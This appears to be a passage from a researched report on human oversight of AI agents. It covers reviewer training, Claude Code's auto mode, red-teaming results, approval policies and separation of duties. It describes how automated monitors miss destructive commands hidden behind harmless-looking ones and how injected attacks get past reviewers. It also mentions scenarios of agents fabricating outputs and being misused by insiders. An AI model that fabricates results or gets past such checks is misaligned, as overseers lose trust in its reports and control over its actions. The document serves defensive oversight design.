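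The list will differ a great deal between jobs, and an accounts clerk would gain almost nothing from a course on reviewing recruitment agents. IMDA describes how X0PA, a recruitment software company, teaches users that its agents may misread an unusual career path, give a less certain assessment of a candidate with little recorded history, or miss something about how a person communicates in an interview.

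### Finding failures to practise on

The best material for training reviewers is in the organisation's own traces. Refused requests, reversed payments and suppliers' complaints are easy to find, but training only on these would teach reviewers to catch the kinds of failure that people already notice. To find the failures nobody noticed, someone has to reread a random sample of approved requests, with the full trace and plenty of time. If one approved request in 200 was bad, a sample of 600 would contain about three. Rereading also turns up harmless requests that look alarming, such as a payment to a new account for a supplier that really had changed banks, and trainers need plenty of those too.

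Published scenarios can fill some gaps. In one from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, a user asks an agent to install a security patch on every device and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has permission to do both, and does. A trainer could use this scenario to teach reviewers to judge each action separately when one request combines them. In another scenario, an agent invents an output after a partial failure, and the agents that depend on it treat the output as true. A reviewer practising on this case would have to trace the output back past the agent that made the request.

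### A fixed order of checks

The earlier sections on injected instructions, hallucinated tools and unsafe plans contain more questions than anyone will ask during a busy afternoon. Reviewers need a shorter routine that they can repeat until it becomes a habit. For the invoice agent, it could be:

1. Read what the user asked for, in the user's own words.
2. Read the exact action, including the recipient and the amount.
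3. Find where the account number, address or file first appeared in the trace.
4. Find each check that the action depends on, and confirm that it ran and succeeded.
5. Work out who could undo the action, and how quickly.
6. Read the agent's explanation.

Reviewers read the agent's explanation last because, if they start with it, they may only check whether it sounds reasonable. IMDA also warns that the reasoning an agent displays may not accurately reflect why it acted. This order is a sensible guess rather than an experimental result. Low-risk requests may need only the first two steps, because reviewers will soon stop following a routine that takes three minutes for every email.

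Besides allowing or refusing an action, reviewers also need the option to hold it and ask someone. A course should name the person to ask for each type of decision.

### One complete exercise

In this invented exercise, Mara, an office manager, has told the invoice agent: "Pay Hartmann's invoice 3381 once the warehouse confirms that all 40 chairs have arrived." The trainee sees her instruction and this trace:

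1. The agent opens invoice 3381, which is for 40 chairs at a total of €6,200, payable to an account ending 2276.
2. It opens Hartmann's vendor record. The account ends in 2276 and hasn't changed for three years.
3. It searches for earlier payments of invoice 3381 and finds none.
4. It requests the warehouse's delivery record. The call returns an error because the warehouse system didn't respond.
5. It searches the mailbox and finds an email from Hartmann's sales desk, which reports that all 40 chairs left the depot on Tuesday.
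6. It proposes a "send_payment" call for €6,200 to the account ending 2276, with the note "Bank details match. No earlier payment. Delivery confirmed."

The trainee has to choose an answer and name the step that decided it. The right answer is to hold the payment and ask the warehouse, because of step 4. Naming the step matters because a trainee can refuse a bad request by luck, or for a reason that would also lead them to refuse good ones.

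A trainee who holds the payment and names step 4 gets this feedback at once:

> That's correct. Mara made the payment depend on the warehouse, and the warehouse system never responded. The email comes from the company that wants the money, and it only shows that the chairs were on their way. You can approve this payment if you phone the warehouse and staff confirm that all 40 chairs are there.

A trainee who approves gets this instead:

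> This payment should have waited. The agent's note reports a confirmed delivery, but the only call that could have confirmed it failed at step 4. This was easy to miss because the account, the amount and the payment history are all in order. Before approving, a reviewer should find the successful call behind each statement in the agent's note.

If the trainee refuses because of the bank details, the feedback should accept the decision but correct the reason, since the two account numbers match.

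Later in the session, the trainee sees a version of the case in which step 4 returns a delivery record signed for all 40 chairs. Refusing this payment is a false alarm. A trainee who refuses both payments has become more suspicious, while one who holds the first and approves the second has probably learned the check. The trainer should put other cases between the two versions so that the second doesn't look like a trick.

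### From practice to a pass standard

Early sessions can contain about as many bad requests as harmless ones, so that trainees see each kind of failure several times. Later sessions should be longer and contain mostly harmless requests, as ordinary work does. Immediate feedback can backfire in these longer sessions, because most of it would confirm that nothing was wrong. The software could interrupt only when a trainee makes a mistake or catches a bad action, and give the number of correct approvals at the end.

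The final test needs limits on both misses and false alarms. For example, a test with 30 bad requests and 90 harmless ones might require a trainee to catch at least 24 of the bad ones and refuse no more than five of the harmless ones. This standard is demanding, because catching 80% with a false alarm rate of 5% requires a d′ of about 2.5, whereas Hossain and colleagues' volunteers reached 1.77 with the best approval screen. An organisation should therefore give the test to its most experienced reviewers before setting the pass mark. If they fail, the problem may be the screen or the test.

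Even a test of this length measures one person's performance imprecisely. A trainee who catches 24 of 30 has missed 20%, but the 95% interval for their true miss rate (Wilson's method) runs from about 10% to 37%. If the same trainee refuses five of the 90 harmless requests, their true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 12%.

Some trainees will therefore pass or fail wrongly. On the bad requests alone, a trainee who would catch 70% in the long run has a 16% chance of reaching 24 out of 30, and one who would catch 80% has a 39% chance of falling short. Improvement is just as hard to detect, because even a rise from 18 out of 30 before the course to 24 out of 30 after it could be due to luck.

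Catching 240 of 300 bad requests would narrow the interval to about 75–84%, but few employers will test one person on that many. Testing ten reviewers on 30 each would produce the same number of answers, so an organisation can learn whether its course works sooner than it can learn whether a particular reviewer is good. The group's interval would be somewhat wider than 75–84%, because the reviewers differ in ability and may all have seen the same cases.

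### Seeded tests and the airport precedent

A trainee in a test knows to expect bad actions. To find out how reviewers perform in live work, an organisation can use seeded tests, which harmlessly place known bad actions among real approval requests.

Airports have done this for years with threat image projection. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes how the system adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener gets feedback on the answer, and the system records the share of projected threats each screener finds. At many airports under EU rules, a screener who falls below a minimum has to take remedial training and pass an image test before returning to work.

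For an agent, the software would put an invented request in the reviewer's queue, on the usual screen. Several safeguards are necessary:

- Nothing harmful can run. The request should have no working tool behind it, so that approving it produces only a message. A rule that cancels the payment after approval is riskier, because one software fault would send real money.
- Staff know that tests occur, but not when. They should report every suspicious request in the same way, including those they take for tests, or they may dismiss a real attack as a drill.
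- The software reveals the test as soon as the reviewer answers or asks for help. Otherwise a careful clerk might spend an hour on it, or phone a real supplier about a change of bank details that never happened.
- Managers don't use the results to punish people.

The last safeguard is needed partly because a reviewer who catches 80% of bad actions and gets three tests a month will miss at least one in 49% of months. Punishing each miss would penalise good reviewers in about half of all months and encourage everyone to refuse anything unusual. But an organisation can reasonably ask someone with a poor record over many tests to retrain, as airports do, before approving more payments, so long as the scores stay out of pay and appraisals.

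The tests also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 projected images. After correcting for the extra missed images in their sample, they found that 34% showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene. The share was 8% when the threat was in a bag and 65% when it was among loose items in a tray. In earlier interviews, screeners had described threats in places where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

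Screeners at that airport found 88% of projected threats on average. If some of the images were recognisable as fake, that figure may overstate how many real threats they would find. Fake payment requests could also be recognisable, for example because the supplier has no history or the invoice number is in the wrong format. A safer method is to copy a real past request and change one detail.

Seeded tests might also help people catch real problems. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker and colleagues had students search for a letter T among Ls. In blocks of 250 ordinary trials, 10% of which contained a T, the students found more of the Ts when the researchers added 50 extra trials with targets and feedback. False alarms stayed below about 2%. A further experiment suggests the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone.

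The extra trials raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% for a clerk who sees 10 bad requests among 200 a month, the software would have to add about 53 fake bad requests, which would increase the clerk's work by over a quarter. A few seeded tests will probably measure performance without improving it much.

The benefit also depended on how closely the extra targets matched the real ones. When students searched for both Ts and Os, the gain for each letter was larger the more often the researchers had used it in the added trials. Eye tracking indicated that students looked more readily at items resembling the tested target, but didn't inspect more items overall. An organisation that adds only test cases with changed bank accounts may therefore leave its reviewers no better at noticing a failed delivery check.

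### Override rates, response times and other live measures

IMDA advises organisations to track how long reviewers take as well as the override rate, and to look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm. These measures take little effort to collect because the software already records the data. They can help organisations find possible problems, but none of them measures the miss rate.

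| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | A sudden fall may mean that people have stopped reading | A reliable agent also produces a low rate, and random refusals produce a high one |
| Response time | Nobody can read a ten-step trace in two seconds | Familiar requests deserve quick answers, and a slow reviewer may be answering the phone |
| Unusual pattern of decisions | A reviewer may need help, or a manager may need to investigate | The one careful person on a lenient team also stands out |
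| Refusals checked by a second person | How many harmless requests the reviewer refuses | It reveals nothing about bad actions that the reviewer approved |
| Seeded tests | The miss rate for the kinds of action tested | Tests are few, and reviewers may recognise them |

A target for response time would be especially unwise. Hossain and colleagues' linked statement of consequences was quicker to use than their full log and apparently no worse, but a manager who wanted longer reviews would have preferred the log. Staff who know that the software times them can also leave a request open while doing something else.

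Checking refusals adds little work, since a clerk who refuses 10 requests a month gives a colleague only 10 to check. Nearly all live requests are harmless, so dividing the needless refusals by the total number of requests gives a fair estimate of the false alarm rate. Seeded tests measure the miss rate, so the two checks together cover both halves of the pass standard in live work. The miss rate will take much longer to estimate reliably, because a reviewer who gets four tests a month needs more than seven months to answer 30.

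Reviewers will probably do worse on live work than in the classroom, even if they have forgotten nothing, because people become more lenient when bad actions are rare. If a reviewer does well in a repeat classroom test but badly on seeded tests, shorter shifts or fewer requests might fix the problem, but another course is unlikely to.

### When to train again

The framework's first version, which IMDA published in January 2026, recommends regular refreshers on new features and common mistakes. A fixed schedule makes sense because the benefits of training seem to fade within months. But a change in the system can make a course out of date immediately. A new model may make different errors from the ones reviewers have practised on, and a new tool brings arguments they haven't learned to read.

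Before deploying a new version of the agent, the organisation can run it on the old practice tasks with no real tools connected. If the new version handles a task correctly, the old version's trace can stay as a general exercise, but it no longer represents what reviewers will see. The organisation adds any new kind of failure to the course. Most updates will need only a few new exercises, but a redesigned approval screen may justify repeating the whole test, because reviewers have learned where to look on the old screen.

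### What official texts require

Version 1.5 of Singapore's advisory framework, dated June 2026, recommends that organisations train overseers to identify common failures, such as inconsistent reasoning or reliance on an outdated policy. It also recommends that organisations regularly audit how well human oversight works. Its guidance on oversight doesn't set a number of training hours or a pass mark.

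The EU's AI Act does impose duties, but lawmakers have softened the most general one. Article 4, which has applied since 2 February 2025, originally required organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Since 27 July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has instead required them to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking account of people's knowledge and the setting in which they use the system. It specifies that organisations don't have to guarantee any particular level in any individual. Article 4 covers ordinary invoice agents as well as riskier systems.

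Two stricter articles cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in recruitment. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret and override its output, stop it safely, and stay aware of automation bias. Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26*, which the July amendment did not change, requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

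Neither article applies yet. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of certain regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

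*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the duty to make people aware of automation bias, arguing that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes. Telling people that an automated aid can fail also seems to do little by itself. An organisation could hold an annual talk on automation bias and keep the attendance list without knowing its reviewers' miss rate. Article 26(2) is a more useful basis for a training programme. It doesn't mention tests, but an employer that has to show "necessary competence" would have a stronger case with test results than with certificates.

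### Skills that reviewers no longer practise

A training programme also depends on knowledge that people used to pick up on the job. A clerk who has booked invoices by hand for years knows which supplier always rounds up and which one bills twice in December. A new clerk who only approves an agent's bookings may never learn this. IMDA's first version warned that agents may take over the entry-level tasks on which new staff train, and basic operational knowledge could then disappear. It advises organisations to identify the core skills of each job and to provide enough training and work experience to preserve them.

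The loss of skill may not appear for years, because experienced clerks are still reviewing and have the skills that new staff no longer develop. These clerks also write the practice cases and decide which answers are right. Once they leave, their successors may not be able to tell good practice cases from bad ones.

One remedy is to keep some of the work manual. If the agent handles 200 invoices a month, a new clerk could book ten of them without seeing its draft, then compare the two versions. The clerk practises the task, and any disagreement may reveal an error that nobody would have noticed from the approval request alone. This takes a few hours each month. How much practice a person needs to stay competent is an open question and probably varies with the job. A clerk who books familiar invoices may need little, while a programmer who has to judge an agent's repair of a live database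 may need to have repaired several databases without an agent's help.

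## Dividing review between people and automated checks

Training can make reviewers better at particular checks, but a busy agent still produces requests faster than anyone can read them properly. Some systems therefore let software answer most requests and send the rest to people. How well this works depends on which actions the software misses and whether people would catch them.

### How auto mode decides

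Claude Code's auto mode is an unusually well-documented automated reviewer. Anthropic began making it the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. Anthropic's current documentation gives it as the normal starting mode on every plan. A proposed tool call goes through up to four steps:

1. Fixed rules apply first. A "deny" rule blocks the call and an "ask" rule sends it to the user, whatever a model might have decided.
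2. Calls that only read or search go ahead. So do edits to files in the project folder, which the user can check later, and commands that match a narrow "allow" rule. Auto mode ignores very broad allow rules, such as one for all Python commands.
3. A second model considers everything else, including most shell commands and web requests. It gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the model considers the call again, this time reasoning step by step, and the new answer stands.

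The last step reduces false alarms but increases misses. In Anthropic's tests, the quick answer alone had a false alarm rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%. With the second look, the rates were 0.4% and 17%. d′, which measures how well a reviewer distinguishes calls it should block from calls it should allow, rises from about 2.9 to 3.6, so the second look does more than make the reviewer lenient. People with the best approval screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment reached only 1.77, but the comparison favours auto mode because its harmless calls came from ordinary traffic, much of it trivially safe.

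The reviewing model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the model's decision, and text planted in an email doesn't reach the model directly. But the model also can't trace a value to its source. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the model can't determine whether the agent looked up that name or invented it, while a person can check the full trace.

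More than twenty default rules block actions such as irreversible deletion, sending data to outsiders, turning off logs, running untrusted code and interfering with other people's work. A specific request from the user lifts most of these blocks but, according to Anthropic's configuration guide, not the built-in rule against sending code or secrets to outsiders. To send them anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

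When an automated check blocks an action, it usually gives the agent a reason, and the agent looks for a safer alternative or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If nobody is available to approve actions, it ends the run. If the check fails to produce a verdict, Claude Code refuses the action.

### Harm that the command doesn't show

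An automated reviewer that reads only commands can miss what they will do, as can a person reading a short approval request. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", a standard command for removing temporary build files. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, and in one of the paper's two examples it deletes the source code.

The researchers built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool with hidden destructive code. Each task had a matching version with the same command and a harmless tool. Across six existing automated reviewers, including auto mode, 35% to 94% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The researchers ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so the result is better evidence about the general approach than about Anthropic's product.

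Caper runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace, records what it does, and gives that record to a model. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state. In its developers' tests, harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, and Caper blocked 1% of the matching harmless tasks. This method works for files because software can restore them. It wouldn't work for a bank transfer, because nobody can try one with real money and then undo it.

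Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about agent security, raised a related doubt the day after Anthropic's announcement. He accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but doesn't see how it could stop a malicious package whose instructions present it as a normal part of running the tests. He also asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

### Evidence from real sessions and simulated attacks

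In Anthropic's comparison of flagged Claude Code sessions, serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level the company tested. The sample included only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data.

The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, which could distort the comparison. Suppose each mode had the same amount of traffic and 50 seriously harmful sessions. If the safety systems flagged 800 manual sessions and 2,100 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked commands attracted flags, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the harm was equal. The distortion could also run the other way. Anthropic's post doesn't give the number of flagged sessions in each mode, so the figures don't show which mode is safer. Anthropic also sells the product it was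 evaluating.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode more directly. Over a two-week pilot, it inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that succeeded. Anthropic strengthened auto mode, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested it again, partly with attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

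Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, which are the better test, auto mode caught about half of what it had previously missed but newly missed about 2% of what it had previously caught, so the improvement extended beyond the examples it had learned. Neither company said in its post whether false alarms rose, and the 7% applies only to attacks designed to find weak points.

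Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) also lists open design questions, including what counts as a user authorising an action and whether to block a risky change when the agent makes it or only when someone tries to run it. Apollo sells its own monitoring product and is looking for more of this testing work, so it isn't disinterested either.

### What a person adds

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers makes it possible to work out how much a person and an automated reviewer would catch together.

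| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

If testers' errors had been independent of auto mode's, testers would have refused 13.6% of the commands that auto mode missed, the same share they refused overall. The combined catch rate would then have been 1 − (0.864 × 0.110), or about 90.5%. Testers would have caught about 16 of the commands that auto mode missed instead of 6, a gap that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

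Even if their errors had been independent, these testers would have added little, because they caught so few commands. A careful reviewer who caught half of the 116 would have raised the total to 94.5%. But that reviewer would have to read every allowed request, or at least every one of a dangerous kind, because nothing marks the actions that an automated reviewer has wrongly allowed.

Asking people to confirm the automated reviewer's blocks could be a much worse arrangement. If blocking a command had required both the testers and auto mode to refuse it, the testers would have released 800 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked. People would probably be warier if they saw that a check had failed. But people who can only overrule blocks mainly correct false alarms, and can't catch anything the automated reviewer lets through.

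### Rules that users write in advance

Letting people set standing rules can also reduce prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, one group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information. The other groups reviewed either all 18 actions or only those that a model referred to them.

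| | Person approves everything | Model refers some actions | Person sets rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreaching actions approved when the person was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The model referred all seven overreaching actions to a person. In that group, the person had approved every such action that went ahead, so the 54% measures people's judgement, not the model's.

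The rules failed for a similar reason. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and they usually approved the action when asked. Most of the reduction in prompts didn't come from their choices either, because five of the roughly seven prompts avoided per person were for actions that no rule covered, which ran automatically.

A firm rule would sometimes have been better. Both actions that read private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without hindering the task, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. They couldn't have known in advance that both actions would be overreach, and a broad "never" can also block useful work. It isn't clear why this group approved more when asked. More than half of its members joined after the random assignment had ended, but the rules also did worst among those who joined before then.

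Narrower rules may be easier to commit to. For example, "Pay Hartmann up to €7,000, only to the account ending 2276" specifies what is approved, while "ask before spending money" leaves each payment to be decided later. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends limiting each standing approval to a specific command, type of input or resource. It also recommends making the riskiest actions ineligible for standing approval or asking about them again at intervals.

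### Measuring how much can run without approval

Organisations also need to know how many approvals they could safely remove. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Microsoft, proposes measuring the total number of approvals an agent needs across the tasks it completes, and the share of tasks it completes with no more than *k* approvals each. When *k* is 0, the second measure is the share of tasks the agent completes without any approval.

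One system labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it, then uses this information to determine whether an action needs approval. Anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. An action can run without approval if only trusted data influenced it. Some actions that send data can also run without approval if every recipient is allowed to read that data. The labels follow fixed rules, so a persuasive email can't change them.

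The researchers tested four agents on simulated office tasks, all using o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025. An agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals and completed 24% of the tasks alone. Adding the labels cut approvals to 32 and raised the share completed alone to 36%. Also hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work cut approvals to 19 and raised the share to 50%. The researchers' own agent, Prudentia, which takes the rules into account when planning, completed 59% alone.

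Prudentia can also ask a person to vouch for a document. If a harmless email contains ten tasks, one decision replaces ten approvals. But that decision matters much more than a single approval, because any instruction injected into the email would then count as trusted. Reducing approvals this way is risky because participants in HAT-Lab seldom noticed that anything was wrong.

The measures count approvals in runs without an attack, on the assumption that a person would stop any attack that reached them. They also cover only security. If a manager asks for invoice 3381 to be paid and the agent misreads its own records and pays 3318, every label may be "trusted" and the payment will go ahead. Kolluri and colleagues state that their method can replace human approval as a defence against injection, but not in general.

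### How many requests one person can review

With the best approval screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the median decision took about 33 seconds. At that pace, a reviewer working without a pause would make roughly 108 decisions an hour, or 870 in eight hours.

Plans should not assume that a reviewer can make 870 decisions a day. A reviewer working at that pace makes 54 decisions in half an hour, and Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts. Four half-hour sessions, separated by other work, would give about 215 decisions a day. If one request in 20 also needs a five-minute phone call, the figure falls to about 150. These estimates are rough because the volunteers made only 12 decisions each.

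A developer who gets 300 prompts a day would need two and three-quarter hours to review them at this pace. The invoice clerk's 200 payment requests a month come to about ten per working day, which would take less than six minutes.

Giving a reviewer more actions than they can handle may do more harm than leaving some to software. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests and then becomes less reliable with each one. About two-thirds of the 125 simulated actions were dangerous. When software sent the reviewer 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57% when it sent every action.

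Turan assumed the rate of fatigue instead of measuring it, and the result depends largely on that assumption. Readers can't tell from the simulation where a real person's limit lies. The simulation does show that each unnecessary request can do harm beyond the seconds it takes, if it leaves the reviewer less alert to a dangerous one.

### Which actions should still go to a person

Anthropic argues for replacing routine approvals because many users approve almost everything or turn prompts off, and the company's testers missed most of the dangerous commands. An automated reviewer with a miss rate of 11% or even 17% is an improvement on that. It also checks the three-hundredth command as thoroughly as the first.

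Anthropic hasn't compared auto mode with someone who reviews a few important actions carefully. In an earlier engineering post, it concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully. In the later announcement, it still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems that customers depend on).

The six cyber agencies led by the Australian Signals Directorate base their advice on the damage a mistake could do, and want human approval before any high-impact action. The poor catch rates are a problem for this approach too, because approval offers no protection if the reviewer hasn't read the request. The best defence of the approach is that high-impact requests can be few enough for a person to read properly, and that a person can phone a supplier or ask a manager what they meant. This is plausible,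 but none of the experiments tested reviewers who saw only a handful of important requests a day.

Both positions would have a person review the most dangerous actions, but not approve every action. They differ more over how to identify the dangerous ones. The agencies leave that decision to designers and operators, while auto mode leaves much of it to a model unless someone writes an "ask" rule.

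AWS agrees with the agencies on this point and wants fixed logic to determine the final risk rating of a request, because text that has misled the agent could also mislead a model that rates the risk. Auto mode reduces this danger by withholding tool results from its reviewer, but a company that wants a person to approve every software release should still write a fixed rule requiring that approval. The company should also test the rule, since one that matches only the start of a command can miss the same action written another way.

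Ordinary changes leave more room for disagreement. AWS suggests that one person approve even low-risk changes, while Anthropic's auto mode lets the agent edit project files without prior review. Anthropic's choice seems reasonable for files under version control, but AWS's is safer for customer records when changes are hard to undo.

For the invoice agent, the division might look like this:

| Action | Review | Reason |
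|---|---|---|
| Read invoices and look up vendors | None beforehand | These calls change nothing |
| Draft a booking | An automated reviewer, with a person reading a sample later | Staff can correct a draft |
| Pay up to €5,000 to an account the company has paid before | Fixed checks, then an automated reviewer | Software can compare the account, the amount and the delivery record |
| Pay more, or pay a new or changed account | The same checks, then a person | The money may be unrecoverable, and confirming the account takes a phone call |
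| Change bank details or delete vendor records | Block outright | The agent's job doesn't require it |

Large payments go through the automated checks and then to a person, and a refusal from either stops the payment. The company makes only ten payments a day, so the clerk could also approve the smaller ones. The strongest argument for handing approvals to software is that there are too many for people to read, which isn't the case at this volume.

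## Separation of duties and the misuse of approvals by insiders

A clerk who approves payments could approve one to a friend's account. Clearer screens, training and automated checks help honest reviewers notice bad actions, but they offer little protection against an insider, someone who uses legitimate access for unauthorised ends. Organisations have a much older defence against insiders called separation of duties, which divides a sensitive process so that no single person can request, approve and carry out the same action.

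### Four roles and the rules for combining them

Most versions of the idea distinguish four roles:

- The requester asks for the action.
- The approver decides whether it may go ahead.
- The executor carries it out.
- The auditor checks afterwards what the others did.

In a company without agents, a purchasing manager might request a payment, a finance manager approve it, a payments clerk send it and an outside accountant audit it.

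Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, use purchase orders to explain why duties should be separated. An employee who can both create and approve orders can invent one and keep the money. If the two steps need different people, the employee has to recruit an accomplice, which raises the risk of getting caught.

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" traces separation of duties in computing to R. Needham, who observed in 1973 that a lock needing two keys is more robust than a lock needing one, because no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open it. In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson made separation of duties one of the two main defences against fraud and error in their model of commercial security. They assigned each step of a process to a different person, and suggested choosing those people at random so that conspirators could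 work together only by luck. Their model also bars anyone who certifies a program for changing protected records from running it. Applied to agents, that rule would stop the person who configures an invoice agent from using it to pay invoices.

The same ideas appear in SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards institute NIST. Under control AC-5, organisations should identify and document the duties that need separate people, and set access rights to match. Staff who administer access should not also administer the audit functions. Control AC-3(2), dual authorisation or two-person control, is stricter. Two authorised people must approve each command that the organisation has selected for this control before it runs.

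Separation of duties can be static, where no one may hold more than one of the separated roles, or dynamic, where people may hold several roles but face limits on how they use them. Simon and Zurko list one static version and four dynamic ones. In the examples below, paying an invoice takes three steps: requesting the payment, approving it and releasing the money.

| Version | Rule | What Ana in accounts may do |
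|---|---|---|
| Static | Nobody may belong to both roles | Request payments, but never approve any |
| Simple dynamic | Nobody may act in both roles at the same time | Request payments, then switch roles and approve some |
| Object-based | Nobody may act twice on the same item | Approve Ben's payments, but not her own |
| Operational | Nobody's roles may cover every step of a task | Request and approve payments, but never release any |
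| History-based | Nobody may perform every step on the same item | Perform any of the steps, but not all three for one invoice |

Simon and Zurko consider static separation too rigid to be practical, because people often have legitimate reasons to act in both roles. Simple dynamic separation is too loose, because the same person could request a payment in the morning and approve it in the afternoon.

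Operational and history-based separation would let Ana request and approve the same payment if someone else released the money. That may be enough if the person releasing the money checks the payment first. But an agent's software usually acts as soon as an approval arrives, so nobody reviews the action after that. The object-based rule is therefore the safest of the flexible versions for agents.

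Real systems can mix these versions. Nash and Poland studied a security device that many businesses used to protect financial transactions. As Simon and Zurko describe it, the system had two separate groups of authorising officers. One or two officers from each group served each day, and every transaction needed one from each. The groups were static, but the daily rota meant a would-be thief needed the right two officers to be on duty on the same day.

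### What changes when an agent does the work

Suppose Ana tells the invoice agent to pay €4,800 to a supplier, and then approves the payment when the agent asks. Ana is both requester and approver, even though the log shows the agent proposing the payment and a person approving it. Her review may catch the agent's mistakes, but it doesn't stop her from making a fraudulent payment.

An agent can also give insiders powers they don't otherwise have. In the firewall-log scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, a malicious insider outside the privileged IT group gives the instruction, and the agent's own permissions let it delete the logs. Security specialists call a trusted program misused in this way a "confused deputy". One remedy is a NIST control that stops designated software from running with higher privileges than its user has. For the invoice agent, this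 would mean checking Ana's rights as well as the agent's before each call.

If the agent signs in with Ana's credentials, the log can't show which of them acted. A payment by a hijacked agent would look like theft by Ana, and Ana could steal money herself and blame the agent. The agencies describe a similar problem with a procurement agent that has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action, which delays detection. The attacker in this scenario needn't be an insider, but an employee who controlled such a tool could hide their actions in the same way.

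Adding an agent to check the invoice agent does not necessarily give a second person control. If Ana writes the instructions for both agents, she can tell the checker to approve whatever she likes, and the log will still show a second name. The agencies recommend agreement among several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and that agreement plus human approval for high-stakes ones. These checks could reduce errors, especially if the agents use different models. But to judge the protection against insiders, an auditor should count the people who can independently block the action, which means finding out who can edit each agent's instructions.

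An agent may itself resemble an insider, because it has legitimate access that it can misuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, warns in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that agents inside an organisation can pose insider threats. It also lists identity management among the open research questions, so organisations are adopting these arrangements before anyone has settled on the best approach.

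### A separate identity for each agent

The agencies recommend making each agent a distinct "principal", with its own identity and cryptographic keys. The organisation keeps a registry of approved agents, regularly compares it with the running agents, and denies access to any agent or key that isn't listed. Agents may not change their own privileges. If one agent delegates work to another without specific approval, the delegation needs an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom.

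A useful log entry would read "invoice agent, acting for Ana, under a permission that Ben granted until 30 June". The software can then keep Ana from approving the payment. It can't do this if the entry reads only "invoice agent", and an entry that reads only "Ana" doesn't show that an agent acted.

Separate identities also let an organisation divide work among agents. The agencies suggest roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them. One agent could read suppliers' emails and another could make payments, with neither able to do both. The paying agent would still depend on information from the reading agent, so a person or a fixed rule has to check the account number before it reaches the paying agent.

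### Who may approve

GitHub, a service where programmers store and review code, has a rule for agents that other organisations could copy. Many projects on GitHub require one or more approvals before a proposed change, called a pull request, becomes part of the code. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that a developer who receives a pull request from Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, can approve it, but that approval doesn't count towards the required number, so another reviewer has to approve it too. An earlier version of the page makes clear that this applies to the person who asked Copilot for the change. GitHub in effect treats that person as an author, even if the agent wrote all the code.

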